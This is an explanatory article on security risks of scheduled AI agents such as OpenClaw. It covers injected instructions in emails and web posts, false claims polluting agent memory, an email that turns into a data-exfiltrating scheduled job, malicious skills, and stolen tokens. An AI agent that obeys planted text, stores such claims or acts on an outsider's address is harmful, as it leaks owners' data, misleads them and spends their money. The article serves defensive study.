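# Security risks of scheduled AI agents that hold account credentials and run third-party skills

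## What a scheduled agent is and how it differs from a coding assistant under review

A scheduled AI agent is a program built around a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). It starts work on a timer or in response to an outside event, without a person asking. People use these agents to sort mail, watch a calendar, send reminders or order supplies. To do this, the agent needs lasting access to its owner's accounts. The owner can also extend it with skills, which are installable add-ons usually written by strangers.

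Coding assistants usually work under closer supervision than scheduled agents. A developer asks for a change, the assistant edits some files, and the developer or a colleague reads the edit before it goes into the product. A poor edit wastes some of the reviewer's time. If a scheduled agent with access to a mailbox and a payment card makes a mistake overnight, it has already sent the mail and moved the money before anyone reviews its actions. Most of the security problems peculiar to scheduled agents follow from this difference, although it is less clear-cut than it first appears.

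### OpenClaw

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of a large language model (LLM) agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is a program with a fixed set of arguments, such as one that writes a file, searches the web or sends an email. The model produces only text. When that text contains a tool call, the runtime, which is ordinary software around the model, carries out the call and returns the result to the model.

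Much of the security research on scheduled agents concerns one product, OpenClaw. It is free, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. He renamed it several times in its first months, so it appears in older articles as Clawdbot or Moltbot. It runs on the owner's computer or on a server, and the owner talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The owner also chooses the language model. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among the options.

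OpenClaw quickly gained stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. Fortune (2026) reported more than 145,000 by early February. Pirch and colleagues reported more than 360,000 in May, which made OpenClaw the sixth most-starred project on the site. A later, undated count in Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* lists 394,500 stars and 2,390 code contributors. Stars measure programmers' attention, but they don't measure how many agents are running with access to someone's mailbox, because a star takes one click and the person who gave it may never have installed the program.

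Findings about OpenClaw apply best to agents built in a similar way. Pirch and colleagues tested three related agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes recurring and scheduled runs in another agent, Hermes. The findings apply less well to vendor-hosted assistants. The vendor manages those assistants' runtime and updates centrally, as Microsoft's security researchers point out, whereas the person who installs OpenClaw takes on responsibility for the machine, the add-ons and the stored data.

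### One run from start to finish

A hypothetical agent runs every 30 minutes, which is 48 times a day or 1,440 times in a thirty-day month. Its owner will watch very few of these runs. The agent can read, send and delete her email, use her cloud drive, and pay with a card that has a limit of 3,000 euros a month. She has also added six third-party skills.

According to OpenClaw's documentation page *How automations work*, schedules run inside the gateway, the long-running process that connects the agent to its messaging channels. The model is not involved until the gateway starts a run. The gateway keeps job definitions in a database, so a restart does not lose them.

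Engineers call this kind of periodic run a heartbeat. The agent checks its tasks and sources, and the model's output determines whether anything happens. Earlier versions of OpenClaw had a separate heartbeat mechanism with a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The first item in the sample checklist was a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how newer versions turn these heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. A fresh setup now creates one such job, the "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default, like the old heartbeat.

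Next the runtime assembles the prompt that the model will receive. According to Pirch and colleagues, it combines the state of the session, the chat history, relevant long-term memory, and descriptions of the available tools and installed skills. Several plain text files supply the standing part of the prompt. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists files that include AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, USER.md for facts about the owner, and MEMORY.md for long-term memory, all of which enter the prompt on the first turn of a new session. A scheduled job can add private notes. The owner may well have written "never pay an invoice from a new supplier" in one of these files, but Pirch and colleagues stress that the files steer the model's output without enforcing anything, and that text arriving later in the prompt can override them.

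The loop then begins with the model calling the mail tool. The runtime executes the call and adds the unread messages, some of them from strangers, to the text it sends back to the model for the next step. In the following steps, the model might call tools to file an attachment on the cloud drive, then answer a customer, then pay for a software subscription with the card. At each step the runtime uses credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on an account) that the owner supplied weeks or months earlier. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps.

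When a run ends, the gateway may send the owner a final message. A check with nothing to report returns the code NO_REPLY, and the owner gets no message. The model generates that code, so the lack of a message is weak evidence that nothing happened. When a message does arrive, it may leave out intermediate steps, because how much of the record the owner sees depends on the channel and the settings.

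A run usually leaves something behind. The agent can update the notes attached to its job, add to its memory files or, if it has the tools, create more scheduled jobs. Together with settings and skills, these make up the agent's persistent state, which carries over from one run to the next. Without it, the agent would be much less useful because it would forget what it learned in earlier runs. But Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that mistakes, planted text and sensitive information also persist and keep shaping what the agent does.

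### Tokens, confused deputies and prompt injection

The most important credential in such a setup is the access token. When the owner connects her mailbox, the mail service asks for her consent and then issues a token, a long string of characters that the agent's software presents with each later request in place of her password. Each token has a scope, which is the set of operations it permits. One token may allow only reading mail, while another may also allow sending and deleting it. Anyone who holds a token can generally use it, because the service checks that the token is valid and covers the operation but cannot check whether the owner wanted a particular message sent. According to Microsoft's researchers, an attacker who uses the agent's identity through the normal interfaces leaves traces that often look like legitimate automation, which makes the intrusion harder to spot.

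Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it holds for someone else. The attacker needs no access of their own. Suppose a stranger emails the invented agent and asks for last year's tax return. The stranger cannot open the cloud drive, but the agent can, and it can also send mail. If it sends the return, no password has leaked, and the owner had authorised each operation the agent performed.

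Language-model agents are so prone to this confusion because the model can treat text in the material it reads as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. Wang and colleagues describe the indirect form, in which an attacker hides the instruction in a web page, document, email or tool output that the agent reads during a legitimate task. Conventional software mostly keeps commands and data apart, but an agent's model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's email in one sequence of text and has to infer from wording and context which parts carry authority. Pirch and colleagues found this mixture of trusted and untrusted text in all four agents they tested, including IronClaw, whose developers made security a primary goal.

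They propose an analogy with operating systems that helps to place the blame. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to the requests that programs make of the kernel, and skills correspond to programs. The language model takes the place of the user, and in operating-system security the user is an untrusted party whose every request the kernel has to check. On this view a model that sometimes follows a stranger's instruction is an expected condition, and the fault lies with a runtime that passes its requests through unchecked. (One can accept the analogy and still want better models. A user who is harder to fool is worth having.)

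An agent can also harm its owner without an attacker. Jin and colleagues observe that the tool layer turns reasoning errors into real actions just as readily as it does injected instructions. For example, a model might misread "cancel the old order" and delete the correspondence about the new one.

The invented agent's six skills bring in more outsiders. Wang and colleagues divide a skill into three layers: metadata that help the agent find the right skill for a task, natural-language instructions, and resources such as reference documents, templates and executable scripts. Pirch and colleagues warn against treating a skill as a fixed sequence of operations, because its instructions go into the prompt and the model then picks tool calls at runtime. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt, which makes it hard to tell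 what a skill does from reading it. The scripts run as ordinary programs. Microsoft's researchers regard installing a skill as equivalent to installing privileged code, and they have reason to, since Unit 42, a threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found malicious skills on OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, as late as this spring.

### Five points of difference

A coding assistant under review follows a procedure that programmers developed for one another long before AI. The assistant edits a separate copy of the code and submits its edits as a proposed change, usually called a pull request, which shows every added and deleted line. A person reads the change and either rejects it or merges it into the main version. The edits have no effect on the product until they are merged, and a developer can then still restore the earlier version from the version-control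 system with a single command.

| | Coding assistant under review | Scheduled agent with accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the run | A developer, with a specific request | A timer or an outside event, under a job the owner set up once |
| What it can reach | The project's code and whatever the developer's session allows | Mail, files, money, and often the machine it runs on |
| When a person sees the result | Before it takes effect | Afterwards, and in some cases never |
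| Whether someone can undo it | Reject the change, or revert it later | Depends on the action; often only with the help of the recipient or the bank |
| Whose code it runs | Mostly the vendor's and the project's own | The runtime's, plus that of every skill author |

The owner of a scheduled agent consents to its runs in advance. When an OpenClaw agent offers to turn a repeated request into a schedule, it restates the job in a plain sentence and creates it only after the owner confirms. It then runs the job once immediately so that she sees real output. She approves a task and a time, but she cannot approve what will be in the inbox three weeks later. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* states that during isolated scheduled runs, "no one is present to clarify or approve." When an incoming message or web request triggers the run, someone else determines the time as well.

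Pirch and colleagues exclude coding agents from their study because these have more tightly controlled execution environments and privileges. That is fair as a generalisation, though a developer's session can hold powerful keys too. The larger difference is that a coding assistant works in a repository, where the text exists in many copies and other people will test it before they rely on it. A scheduled agent may have access to a mailbox, which contains what other people have written in confidence and receives the password-reset links for most of the owner's other accounts.

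The third and fourth points are connected, because a late review matters much less when someone can still repair the damage. Some of the agent's actions are easier to undo than others. Mail services commonly keep deleted messages for a while, so the owner may get one back if she notices in time. A card payment moves money at once, and a refund depends on the merchant or the bank. She cannot take back a sent message, and if it contained the tax return, she cannot undo the disclosure. After a crash, OpenClaw's scheduler can revoke an interrupted run and record the failure, but it cannot reverse outside effects already under way. A scheduled job can also do a fair amount before anything stops it, since a job in its own session may run for up to 60 minutes unless the owner sets a shorter limit.

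Review protects coding work less completely than the table suggests. It only guards against effects that wait for the merge, and an assistant often runs commands and tests that take effect on the developer's machine before a reviewer sees any code. The reviewer also sees only the proposed edit, which may not include everything the assistant did. If a faulty change is merged, reverting it restores the code but not any customer data it erased in the meantime.

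Software projects have depended on strangers' code for decades, so coding assistants also carry the risk of running it. A scheduled agent adds third-party skills, which run where the agent has access to a mailbox and a payment card. A skill's written instructions can change the agent's behaviour even if the skill contains no script.

### Coding assistants that run on a timer

One objection to this distinction is that coding assistants also hold keys, install skills and run on schedules. *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents* (Levi, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, describes how this works. In April 2026, Anthropic added "routines" to its coding assistant Claude Code as a research preview. A routine combines a prompt with access to a code repository and connections to other services, and it starts on a schedule, on a request from another program or on an event in the repository.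 ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot Studio also have schedulers, and anyone can run a command-line coding agent from their own computer's task scheduler. Because nobody will be there to answer permission prompts, owners of such jobs typically approve the agent's tool use in advance. The agent then runs with access to nearly everything the developer can access, including the keys to servers and cloud accounts.

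The objection is correct about the products. A coding assistant that runs every night with its owner's cloud keys and merges its own changes belongs in the right-hand column of the table, whatever its maker calls it. The contrast is between ways of running an agent, and changing a single setting can move a product from one column to the other. For example, Levi rates a routine that updates a project's software dependencies and opens draft pull requests as a moderate risk, because a person and a set of automatic tests check each draft before it reaches the product. Switching on automatic merging would raise the rating by two classes. The ratings are his own judgement and his employer sells security software, so the number of classes should not carry much weight, but the reasoning does not depend on that number.

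A scheduled agent's actions can also be put under review. If the invented agent only wrote drafts and its owner sent them herself each morning, its outgoing mail would be under review in the same sense as a pull request. It would still wake 48 times a day, read strangers' messages and hold a token for the mailbox. OpenClaw can already hold a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) until the owner answers a prompt. The same agent can therefore have its outgoing mail reviewed but not its deletions, so asking which actions take effect before anybody has looked at them will often be more useful than asking whether OpenClaw or Claude Code is the safer product.

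Products still differ in where they run, which affects how far the OpenClaw evidence applies. Levi notes that a routine in a vendor's cloud cannot read the files on a laptop or use the keys in its home directory; it can use only the connections its owner granted. An OpenClaw agent on a personal computer may be able to read those files and use those keys. Findings about attackers who take over the host machine therefore have little bearing on the owner's laptop when the agent runs in a vendor's cloud. Findings about what an agent does with a mailbox apply much better to cloud agents, because a token with permission to send and delete mail gives an agent the same power wherever it runs.

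## What changes when nobody is watching the run

A scheduled agent has the same powers, and holds the same mailbox token, as it did when its owner typed each request. But it reads more text from outsiders, because it checks its sources on every run, whether or not the owner wants anything from them. Nobody is there to answer when a run needs permission, so owners tend to grant permissions in advance. Problems can also continue for longer before anyone notices. These effects call for different remedies, and an owner can remove one without changing the others.

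### Where a scheduled run takes place

A run can affect later work through its session. A session is one continuing conversation, and the runtime sends its history to the model again at each step. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a scheduled job can use four kinds of session:

| Session | What the run starts with | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| Main | The owner's main conversation, with its existing context | Into that conversation |
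| Current | The last part of the conversation in which the owner created the job | The final answer goes back into that conversation |
| Isolated | A fresh session without earlier conversation | Into the job's own record, and to a chat if the owner wants it there |
| Custom | A named session that persists between runs | Into that session, where later runs build on it |

A scheduled job that the owner sets up in a chat uses the current session by default, while one she creates from the command line is isolated. Programmers call these cron jobs, after the Unix scheduler, and OpenClaw's *Automations* keeps "cron" as an alias for the current commands.

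Heartbeats, by contrast, ran in the main session by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, which documents the feature shortly before its retirement. A setting could give each heartbeat a fresh session, but the page recommends it mainly to save money. It cut the text sent to the model from about 100,000 tokens (here, the word fragments vendors bill by) to between 2,000 and 5,000. OpenClaw says the "Proactive check" that replaced the heartbeat still uses the main conversation.

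That default makes sense because a check for urgent mail works better when the model has the owner's recent conversation in its context, since what counts as urgent depends on what she is working on. But strangers' emails from a background run then stay in the history of her own conversation, where even the heartbeat prompt looked like an ordinary user message.

An isolated session blocks only one of the ways an earlier run can affect a later one. It drops the earlier conversation, but the prompt still includes the long-term memory files unless the owner also chooses the lighter context, which leaves them out.

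Hermes, Nous Research's agent, also distinguishes heartbeats from cron jobs. A heartbeat runs in the current conversation whenever that conversation is idle and the interval has passed, while a cron job starts a new session each time. The Claude Code routines that Levi describes, which start from a saved prompt, are closer to cron jobs than to heartbeats. Findings about heartbeats apply to another product only to the extent that its background runs share a conversation or memory with the owner's requests.

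### How exposure adds up

Suppose that each hostile item (say, an email or web page with a planted instruction) has a chance p of succeeding, and that the agent reads n of them. One item fails with probability 1 − p. If the items are independent of one another, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, (0.99)^100 is about 0.37, which makes P about 63%. Other values give:

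| Chance per item (p) | 10 hostile items | 100 hostile items | 1,000 hostile items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If an agent's owner switches to a model that is one-tenth as likely to be fooled by each source, and then has it read ten times as many sources, her risk is the same as before.

In this formula, n is the number of hostile items the agent reads. The invented agent runs 1,440 times a month, but most runs will find no hostile items. If 20 hostile emails arrive in a month, a p of 1% gives a P of 18%. Those 20 emails would also have arrived if the owner had asked for one summary each morning, so for a mailbox, running 48 times a day adds less risk than it might seem to. Scheduled runs add more risk when the agent reads sources the owner would never have opened herself, such as forums and news feeds, or when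 it rereads the same message on later runs, since each reading gives the attack another chance to succeed.

How much a new OpenClaw installation reads depends on its version. The default heartbeat prompt was once broad. OpenClaw described its wording as a nudge to review the inbox, calendar, reminders and queued work, and a sample task list had the agent triage the inbox every 30 minutes and scan the calendar every two hours. In later versions, the prompt instructed the model to keep to the notes attached to the job, and recurring inbox checks were left for the owner to create. The owner therefore decides, to a fair extent, how much the agent reads.

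The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can make its estimate too high or too low. If half of all agents were immune to an attack and the other half had a p of 2%, the average would still be 1%, but after 100 items the attack would have succeeded on only 43% of agents, compared with 63% by the formula. Resending a failed email also adds less risk than the formula implies, because the same model reads it with the same settings. But attackers learn from their failures, which raises p over time, and one success may leave something in memory that makes the next one easier. Agents with different owners are not independent either, because a wording that works on a popular model may work on thousands of them in the same night.

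The 1% is a round number for the arithmetic. The real value depends on the model, the runtime, what the attacker wants the agent to do and, above all, how hard the attacker tries. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to defences written into the model's prompt succeeded at least 90% of the time across twelve settings. Maloyan and Namiot treat this as supporting evidence only, because they read the experiments as being about jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. But the result is still a reason to distrust a low rate measured on a fixed list of attacks, since an attacker who can rewrite an email until it works has a higher p than the one measured.

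### False claims that contain no instruction

A false claim can influence an agent without the model obeying a planted instruction, because the model only has to accept the claim as true. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced such claims from a background run into the agent's memory and then into the advice it gave its owner.

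Their experiments simulated Moltbook, a Reddit-style site whose users are mostly AI agents. Testing on the real site would have exposed other people's agents to the false posts, so they built a private copy, MissClaw, from Moltbook's open-source code. They ran the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026 with five personas, ranging from Bold to Skeptical. All five used the same tools and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

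The nine planted posts covered three domains. In software security, they recommended versions of real packages that have publicly known flaws. In finance, they promoted the riskier of two invented cryptocurrency services. In academic research, they cited papers that do not exist. None contained a command. After the agent read a post during a heartbeat, the experimenters gave it a related task, as its owner would, and counted its answer as misled if it followed the post without mentioning the risk.

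When the question came in the same session, the Bold agent gave a misled answer 61% of the time, averaged over the three domains. That was the highest rate for any persona, and it came from the condition with the strongest social cues, in which a moderator had posted the claim and every comment agreed with it. The average over all five personas was about 47%, and the Skeptical agent's rate was 17%. Agreement in the comments had more influence than the moderator's name, and anyone who can open several accounts can easily fake it. Web search barely helped at this stage, lowering the overall average to 44%. On the financial questions, it raised the Bold agent's rate from 67% to 92%. The services in those questions were invented, so no search could have exposed them, but an owner who asks about something obscure is in roughly the same position.

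The later experiments asked whether a claim could outlive its session. After the heartbeat came some unrelated tasks, then a request to save what the agent had learned, in one of several strengths. The experimenters then opened a fresh session and asked their question. Zhang and colleagues did this once with the agent sent straight to the false post, and once with the agent browsing a feed in which one post in twenty was false. The table gives their averages over the three domains, without web search:

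| How the owner asked the agent to save | Saved, sent to the post | Misled later, sent to the post | Saved, 1 false post in 20 | Misled later, 1 false post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Explicit request to review the session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

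The paper's headline figures of 91% and 76% come from the bottom row, where the agent went directly to the false post. The right half of the table will be more realistic for most owners, though even there, one planted post in twenty is a high proportion. Web search helped more in a fresh session than in the original one, reducing the 76% to 42% and the 18% to 11%.

In the top row, where there was no request to save, no false claim reached long-term memory, and no agent gave the bad advice in a fresh session. This is good evidence that the planted posts caused the mistakes and that the model was not making them on its own. It also means that the lasting damage depended on someone asking the agent to remember. That gives less protection than it seems to, because owners do ask, and because some configurations of OpenClaw have a model pick out material to save before the runtime condenses a long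 conversation. CoPaw, a related agent, writes to its memory even more readily.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because each average appears to come from about 45 runs. In the diluted feed, a direct instruction to save produced a lower rate than a polite request, but the difference was only two runs. Haiku 4.5 also graded the answers, though people checked a sample. Zhang and colleagues tested one model family on one site, and a stronger model might do better. The route itself requires only an agent that reads outside material in the background and later uses the same context or memory to answer its owner.

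OpenClaw's developers have since closed part of that route. After a proposal in an issue of 16 February 2026, an update removed from the session's history any heartbeat that had nothing to report. Before that, everything such a heartbeat had read could remain in the history. The update does not change how heartbeats that do report something are handled, and Zhang and colleagues object that the agent still processes outside material in the same context as the owner's conversation. They would prefer a separate context for heartbeats and a record of where each memory came from, but they tested neither.

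### An email that becomes a scheduled job

A detail that an agent remembers can affect its actions as well as its answers, long after the person who supplied it has gone. Maloyan and Namiot call this a sleeper channel. Untrusted text enters through one surface, persists, and later takes effect through another without further action by the attacker. The text may persist as a memory note, a skill that the agent wrote for itself, a changed file or a scheduled job.

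The main scenario begins with an email from an outsider that recommends a daily health check and includes a web address the outsider controls. The agent's memory function condenses the email into a note and keeps the address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the daily check mentioned in the email. The agent retrieves the note and creates a scheduled job that sends its results to that address after every run.

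OpenClaw lets only the owner create jobs, and in this scenario the rule works as intended, because the owner did ask for the job. But she didn't choose the address, and the runtime has no record that it came from a stranger. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, except that here the owner's own request is part of how the attack works.

The delay also makes the cleanup harder. The owner has to delete the email, the note and the job separately. If she eventually finds an unfamiliar address in a job's settings, she has to trace it to a message that looked like ordinary advice and that she may have read weeks earlier.

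Maloyan and Namiot did not measure a success rate for the attack as a whole, leaving that to a follow-up study with at least 200 runs per condition. They did check the steps against OpenClaw's source code as of 27 April 2026, and confirmed that the scheduler accepted any web address as a destination. The scenario also requires the scheduler and outgoing network access to be switched on, a more open configuration than the baseline they took as the default. The invented agent has both, as would most agents used for this kind of work.

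A small probe tested the last step. An unnamed frontier model received the memory note with the outsider's address, the owner's request, and OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content. In 19 of 20 trials it produced a valid job that reported to the outsider, and in the other it returned an empty result. A two-stage variant ended the same way in 7 of 10 trials. Because the note was in place from the start, these trials don't measure how often an email gets that far and can't be used to estimate p. They suggest that a warning in the prompt is weak protection when the owner herself has asked for the action. Refusing would have meant rejecting the owner's plain request, and the model had no reliable way to tell that she had never looked at the address.

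The early steps do not require a timer, since an agent that runs only on request can store the same note and misuse it in the same way. With a schedule, a single mistake repeats every day as part of a job the owner remembers asking for. As a remedy, Maloyan and Namiot propose an approval check that considers where the data behind an action came from.

### Permissions granted in advance

A permission prompt stops the program until a person answers. If the prompt appears at three in the morning, the run can wait, fail, or continue using a permission granted on an earlier day.

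When a scheduled job needs approval to run a shell command, OpenClaw sends a request to the owner's connected devices and the run waits. If the owner answers "Always allow", OpenClaw creates a standing grant of limited scope, and later runs go ahead without a new request. The owner can list and revoke these grants. Scheduled jobs that use apps connected through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fail with an error message if an app requires someone to approve an action interactively, rather than falling back on broader credentials.

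After a few mornings of finding that her nightly job stopped at the first prompt, an owner will probably choose a standing grant, which takes one tap and prevents the interruption. But she bases that decision on one command in one run, and the material that leads the model to issue the command changes with every run. Maloyan and Namiot found that OpenClaw's approval check, in the version they examined, evaluated the command itself but not where the data behind it came from. It also covered only shell commands, so creating a scheduled job or writing to memory did not trigger it.

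The owner also gives permission in advance for the tools a job may use. When an agent creates a job, OpenClaw limits the job to the tools the agent had at that moment, and the agent cannot add more later. When the owner creates a job without naming any tools, the job may use all of them. The default is therefore safer for jobs the agent creates. An owner who types a quick command to schedule a calendar summary may also be giving the job access to her email and the shell.

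Granting permission in advance can be at least as safe as answering prompts. An owner who allows a job to read the calendar and do nothing else has probably thought harder about it than someone who taps "allow" on a phone while waiting in a queue. The limit also still applies overnight, when the owner is asleep and can't judge a request. The risk comes from broad permissions that owners grant because narrower ones kept interrupting the work.

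Some scheduled jobs don't need a language model, and running them without one removes the risk of prompt injection. OpenClaw can run a fixed command or script on a timer without calling a model. These commands bypass the agent's approval rules, but only an administrator can create them, and what they run does not depend on the contents of an email. This works well for a nightly backup or a check of free disk space, but not for sorting mail, because a person or a model has to read the messages.

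A run's permissions can also depend on what started it. For jobs the owner scheduled, the job's instructions may override some of the standard rules for unattended runs, and the agent may delete a job that is no longer needed. Neither is allowed when an outside web request starts the run. The distinction is sensible, but it is only guidance in the model's prompt.

### How long a bad run can go on

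Suppose the invented agent starts misbehaving at a random moment, perhaps because of a planted note in its memory. If its owner checks its run history once a week, the problem will have lasted three and a half days on average, or 168 runs, by her next check. Checking daily would reduce the average to 24 runs. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume she spots the problem the first time she looks.

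Checking once may well not be enough, because scheduled agents are designed to stay silent when they have nothing to report. In an earlier version of OpenClaw, heartbeats ran but by default sent no messages outside the program. Later versions send alerts to the owner's direct messages. Even when delivery was on, the runtime discarded any reply that began or ended with the all-clear code HEARTBEAT_OK if the rest was 300 characters or fewer. This rule spared owners pointless notes, but it would also have discarded a short warning, such as one about an odd payment, if the model had attached it to an all-clear by mistake.

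According to OpenClaw, a heartbeat could record a meaningful result without notifying anybody, and the runtime would then supply that result to the model at the owner's next message. The agent's context would then include something the owner had never seen. The chat window also hid heartbeat prompts and quiet replies, although the underlying transcript could still contain them.

Before heartbeats recently became ordinary scheduled jobs, they skipped a run if they had no way of reaching the owner. OpenClaw warns people who upgrade that their migrated jobs no longer do this, so a job with a broken delivery route now runs anyway. The owner can find the failed delivery in the job's history, or hear about it if her failure alerts work.

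Time limits cap a single run, but the cap can be high. A heartbeat could last up to ten minutes by default. If it started a command in the background and resumed when the command finished, the ordinary agent limit applied instead, which was 48 hours by default. Owners can also restrict a job to certain hours of the day, but OpenClaw does not do this by default, so the agent keeps running all night. Restricting it to the daytime does not make an attack less likely to succeed, but more of the consequences occur when the owner might notice them.

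People hardly watch attended agents either, but an owner who tells her agent to clear the inbox comes back to a result she asked for and has some idea of what it should look like. A scheduled check that reports nothing looks the same whether it found nothing, failed to run properly or did something harmful. Frequent runs can help the owner discover unfamiliar payments sooner if the agent's jobs include flagging them, but that benefit disappears when the agent that reports on a payment is also the one that made it.

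### An agent that only reads and reports

Suppose the owner is worried by these risks and limits the hypothetical agent's access. It can now only read her mailbox, and it has no access to her card or cloud drive. It writes her a summary each morning and can't send messages to anyone else.

The scheduled agent can no longer do most of the damage it could have done. It cannot pay an invoice, delete correspondence or forward her tax return. It also needs very little permission in advance. It still reads strangers' emails every day, so p and n in the exposure formula are unchanged, but a successful attack can now do less damage.

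An attack now succeeds if the summary misleads the owner. Every harmful result in the heartbeat study was of this type, because Zhang and colleagues counted bad recommendations, which do no damage until somebody acts on them. A summary might report that a supplier has changed its bank details, when the only source is an email from someone pretending to be the supplier. The owner then makes the payment herself, using authority she had withheld from the agent. The original email's odd sender address and urgent tone might have made her suspicious, but the summary leaves them out.

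Omissions are harder to catch. If planted text leads the model to omit a bank's warning from its summary, the owner sees a normal summary of the other messages. She could find the omission only by reading the mailbox herself, which she set up the agent to avoid.

An agent that is only supposed to read may be able to do more. If it can open web pages, it can also send information out, because the address it requests may contain text that whoever runs the site will receive. If it writes to a memory that other runs use, it changes what those runs will do. And if the morning summary runs in the owner's main conversation, an agent with all its usual tools will still have the emails in its context when the owner next asks it to pay for something. A read-only token does not prevent that last problem. The reading has to happen in a separate session with its own memory, and the session that acts should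 get as little of the original text as possible. OpenClaw recommends connecting a Gmail account through a restricted reader, with a separate step for verifying the reader's boundary.

With those gaps closed, a reading agent is about as safe as a scheduled agent can be while still being useful, and for many people a morning summary is most of what they wanted. The remaining risk depends on how much the owner trusts the summary. Linking each item to its original message would let her check any she plans to act on, but it would not show her the messages the summary leaves out.

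## How much damage a compromised agent can do

An agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change, send, spend or destroy if an attacker took control of it or it made a mistake. The term refers to the size of a possible loss, not its likelihood, and an owner can reduce either without changing the other. For example, moving tax returns off a cloud drive that the agent can access keeps it from leaking them, though it remains as easy to fool as before. Switching to a model that is harder to fool makes a leak less likely, but the agent could still expose any returns left on the drive.

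The expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In the earlier example, 20 hostile emails a month with a 1% chance each gave an 18% chance that at least one would succeed. If a success costs 3,000 euros, the expected loss is about 546 euros a month. Switching to a model that is a tenth as likely to be fooled reduces that to about 59 euros. Keeping the old model but leaving only 300 euros within the agent's reach reduces it to about 55. The results are nearly the same, but the owner can check how much money the agent can reach, while the 1% is a guess about attackers who can change their methods. Limiting the money also caps the loss in the worst month at 300 euros, whereas an owner who only switched models would still lose the full 3,000.

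### What determines the size of the loss

The damage depends on what the agent can access, what it can do there, whether anyone can undo it, and how long it continues before someone notices. A read-only token for a mailbox can expose ten years of mail but can't change any of it. Early detection limits some losses more than others. Card fraud grows each day it goes unnoticed, but copying a file takes seconds, and discovering the theft that afternoon won't get the copy back.

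The damage also depends on how the attacker gets in. Planted text works through the model, so the attacker can do only what the agent's tools allow, and only during a run. A stolen token works from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the owner has switched the agent off. An attacker who controls the gateway can use everything it connects to and often everything on the machine. *Beyond the Hype*, published by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, lists saved keys and passwords, browser profiles, messaging accounts, and what the agent remembers about its owner's life among the things such an attacker could reach. The attacker also gets the agent's scheduler, and a job left there can let them back in after the owner thinks she has removed them.

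Microsoft has advised against running OpenClaw on a standard personal or work device, according to TechRadar's *'The math is simple'*. On a spare computer with nothing else on it, a compromised agent can't reach the owner's browser profiles or family photos, but it can still reach the mailbox just as easily.

Like Microsoft's researchers, SecurityScorecard expects owners to be slow to discover a hijacked agent, but it offers no measured detection times.

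### How access spreads from one account to others

An attacker who controls an agent with access to a mailbox can often take over accounts that the owner never connected to the agent. Most websites let anyone who knows the owner's email address request a password reset, and they send the reset link to that address. Whoever reads the link can then choose a new password. Read-only access to the mailbox is enough, provided the agent has some way to pass the link on. A second login step usually prevents this if it uses a phone app or a hardware key, but not if it sends a code to the same mailbox.

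A stolen refresh token can extend a thief's access to an account. The access tokens that mail and storage services issue often expire after about an hour, so the service also issues a refresh token, which the agent's software exchanges for a new access token whenever it needs one. Scheduled agents depend on this to keep running overnight without asking the owner for consent again. A thief who gets only the access token can use it until it expires. One who also gets the refresh token, along with any identifying details the service requires from the software, can keep renewing access until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. Some services revoke refresh tokens when the owner changes her password and others don't, so after a theft she also needs to withdraw the agent's access in the settings of each connected account.

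An attacker may not need to fool the agent to misuse its accounts. Wang, Ba and colleagues warn in their survey that attackers can reuse exposed credentials outside the agent, especially those that are long-lived or stored without encryption. Malware that collects passwords and keys from infected computers existed long before AI agents, and it can copy a file containing an agent's credentials even if it wasn't designed to target agents. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported what was then the first confirmed theft of an OpenClaw configuration by this kind of malware.

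Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes an OpenClaw setup in which all the keys were in one plain-text file that every skill could read, and reports that a campaign of malicious skills targeted that file. Auth0 sells login and authorisation services, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but OpenClaw's own documentation supports much of it. Plain-text credentials still work, and the agent can read them if they are in files it can inspect. The owner can instead store a reference to a secret kept elsewhere, but has to set this up for each credential. According to the documentation, this reduces the "local blast radius" only once the owner has moved every supported credential and an audit finds no plain text left.

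The references also don't cover every secret. OpenClaw's list for version 2026.6.9 includes secrets that the owner supplies but excludes those that the program manages as it runs, such as the access and refresh tokens that services issue through the standard OAuth procedure. An owner could therefore complete the migration and still have her mailbox's refresh token on the machine in some other form.

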